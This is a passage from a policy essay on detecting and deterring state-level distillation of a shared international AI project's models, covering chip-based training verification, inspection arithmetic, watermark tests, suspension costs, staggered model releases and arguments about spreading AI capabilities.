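### Checking what went into a model

Counting a state's chips shows how much training it could do, and its training records could show what it trained on. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check such records without revealing them.

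1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its memory, at moments the developer can't predict, along with a digital fingerprint of that copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, and gives the inspector fingerprints of it.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the stored fingerprints and look for tampering.
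4. On a neutral cluster that both sides trust, they repeat short segments of the training to check that the transcript really leads to the saved weights.
5. A program on that cluster then checks whether the data and the finished model comply with the rules.

The last step could include a search of the training data for the project's outputs. The host would load its record of the answers it had sent to the country, and the program would look for matches. Neither side would see the other's data. However, the program would reliably find only close copies. If another model had reworded the answers, the program would have to look for similar meanings, and it could mistake independent work for copies because separate solutions to the same mathematics problem are often similar. The host would also have to keep its users' conversations, including those of hospitals and law firms that had asked it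 not to.

The number of inspections needed rises quickly as runs get smaller. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors must check each year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. The table applies his formula to a country with 100,000 H100s. The first two rows are his examples, and the other two use figures from the distillation table above.

| Forbidden run | Compute | Chip inspections per year |
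|---|---|---|
| Projected model with a trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 |
| GPT-3, a model from 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 24,300 |
| Student with 400 billion weights, short exchanges | 7.7 × 10²² FLOP | About 100,000 |
| Student with 32 billion weights, 1.2 million examples | 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | About 3.3 million |

To catch the smallest run, inspectors would have to visit every chip 33 times a year. Shavit acknowledges that his system does not cover small training runs or the fine-tuning of existing models, and that many older chips lack the necessary security features. Nobody has yet found a provably reliable way to detect a forged transcript. With reinforcement learning, the developer also can't commit to the training data in advance, because the model generates it during training.

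These records would therefore be more useful for checking large, declared runs than for finding secret ones. If a state asks permission to train a big model, the host can require evidence that the training data contains no outputs from the host's model. But a state that distils on a hundred hidden chips will not produce a transcript to check.

### Testing a suspect model

Inspectors who can't find the training run might examine the finished model for signs of its teacher model. The best sign would be a watermark that survives training. Other signs are weaker. Shared mistakes, for example, may occur because both models were trained on the same books.

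A student model may also show no visible trace of its teacher, as CTGT's finance experiment suggests. If a distiller collected only mathematics and code, the student might resemble the project's model in skill but in little else.

These tests all require access to the suspect model. The MIRI draft has a technical body that can evaluate models from declared training runs, while other countries see them only with the owner's consent. The same body could hold the host's watermark key and run the test, so that the host wouldn't get the member's model and the member wouldn't learn how to remove the mark. But a state can keep a secret model away from the testers, for example by using it only inside its intelligence service, where no outsider would see its answers.

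The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country to look for hidden sites. The United States and China would both have to agree to each one, and the inspected country would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. It would be hard to empty a data centre in that time, but a student model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The inspectors may search people leaving the site, but the state could already have sent a copy elsewhere over a network.

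People may be a better source of evidence than power meters or satellites, which cannot show where a dataset came from. Someone has to collect the outputs, clean them and train the student model, and anyone involved could disclose the data's origin. Scher and colleagues propose confidential reporting channels, a ban on retaliation, and asylum for informants and their families.

### What a suspended state loses

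A state that expects the host to catch it will compare the benefit of a student model with the cost of suspension. The expected cost is roughly

p × (A + T − S)

where p is the chance of suspension, A is the value of access to the project's models, T is the value of AI-related trade and other benefits, and S is how much of this the student could replace.

Suppose access is worth $10 billion a year to a country, trade and other benefits are worth another $5 billion, and the chance of losing both through suspension is 30%. If the host catches the country while it is still collecting outputs, the country has no student model to replace the lost access, and the expected cost is $4.5 billion. If the country has already trained a student worth $8 billion a year, the expected cost falls to $2.1 billion. A country that expected to gain $3 billion from distillation would therefore go ahead if it thought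 it could finish before anyone noticed.

Early detection therefore matters even if it doesn't lead to proof, and so do broad penalties. If the host could withdraw only API access, the expected cost in the second case would fall to $600 million. Forethought's threat to end all AI-related trade is much stronger, because a student model can't replace lost customers and suppliers. It is also harder to carry out. The members would lose a trading partner, and patients in the suspended country would lose a tool their doctors relied on, perhaps because of a secret programme that neither the patients nor the doctors knew about.

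The MIRI draft allows a wider range of responses. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the coalition finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions, and in the worst case members may sabotage or attack the facilities. Attacking a country would be far out of proportion to most distillation. More monitoring and a temporary loss of chips seem more reasonable, and the coalition could impose them on weaker evidence than a full suspension would require.

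Suspension hurts a state more as time passes, because the project's models improve and the student becomes outdated unless the state can update it from other teachers or with its own research. But no penalty can take the student back. A state that withdraws from the MIRI agreement must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters. It could keep 16 H100s, and their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes is enough to hold and run the 800-gigabyte student. That isn't enough to serve a whole country, but it could give a small cyber unit a capable assistant.

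### Holding back the newest models

The host could also give outer members each new model some months after the founders get it, so that a distiller gains less. If the delay is six months, and a state then needs three months to collect outputs and train a student, the finished student will be at least nine months behind the founders' best model. The founders would also have six months to repair software flaws that the new model can find before anyone else can use the model to exploit those flaws.

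A six-month delay leaves honest members with worse medical advice and weaker software tools in the meantime. Competition from free models limits how long a delay they will accept. If open-weight models stayed about four months behind the best closed ones, as in Epoch AI's recent figures, a six-month delay would often leave outer members with a model no better than one they could download, and they would have little reason to promise anything in return for it. A project with a real monopoly could impose a longer delay, since no new open-weight models would compete with its own.

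A delay does more to preserve a lead than to prevent misuse. A model that can help design a dangerous virus can still do so six months later, so the delay helps only if governments have used the time to prepare.

The host could vary the delay by subject. It might give a member the newest model for medicine at once but hold back the model's programming skills, which are more useful for AI development. The host could also vary the delay by conduct, shortening it for countries that accept more inspections. This would reward openness as well as penalize cheating, and the host could lengthen the delay again without the disruption of a full suspension.

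### The case for letting capabilities spread

Preventing distillation completely might not be desirable, because it would leave a few governments in control of a technology that everyone else needed. Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of an international project compared with regulated private companies, and says this is one of its main hesitations. Its proposal tries to limit American power by giving the leaders of every founding country, but not those of outer members, access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres.

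A student model would give the partner states some protection. If the host raised its prices or threatened to cut them off over an unrelated dispute, they could keep their hospitals and ministries running on a slightly worse model. A host that knew this would have less power over them and might treat them better. LawAI makes a related argument that American policy should target illegitimate access to models and avoid rules that would distort an open and competitive market.

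Scher and colleagues share the worry about power, and argue that on the present course one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. But they would stop everyone from building it, because they think spreading the ability would increase the number of actors who might cause a catastrophe. If they are right about the danger, wider access would protect countries from one another but risk something worse.

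The case for spreading capabilities is strongest for ordinary work such as translation, teaching and medicine, where an extra independent supplier does little harm, and weakest for help with pathogens or cyberattacks, where one careless or malicious owner could do great damage. Secret distillation favours states willing to break their promises, and it isn't needed to spread capabilities. A project could instead publish the weights of its older models, or license members to distil newer ones for particular purposes. Licensed members would have less reason to cheat, and inspectors could concentrate on the rest.

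A licence would still need limits on what the finished student model can do, because general reasoning skills learned from harmless material can help with dangerous tasks. The project could require members to submit each student model to the technical body for testing before they use it. A state that distils in secret would avoid those tests as well.
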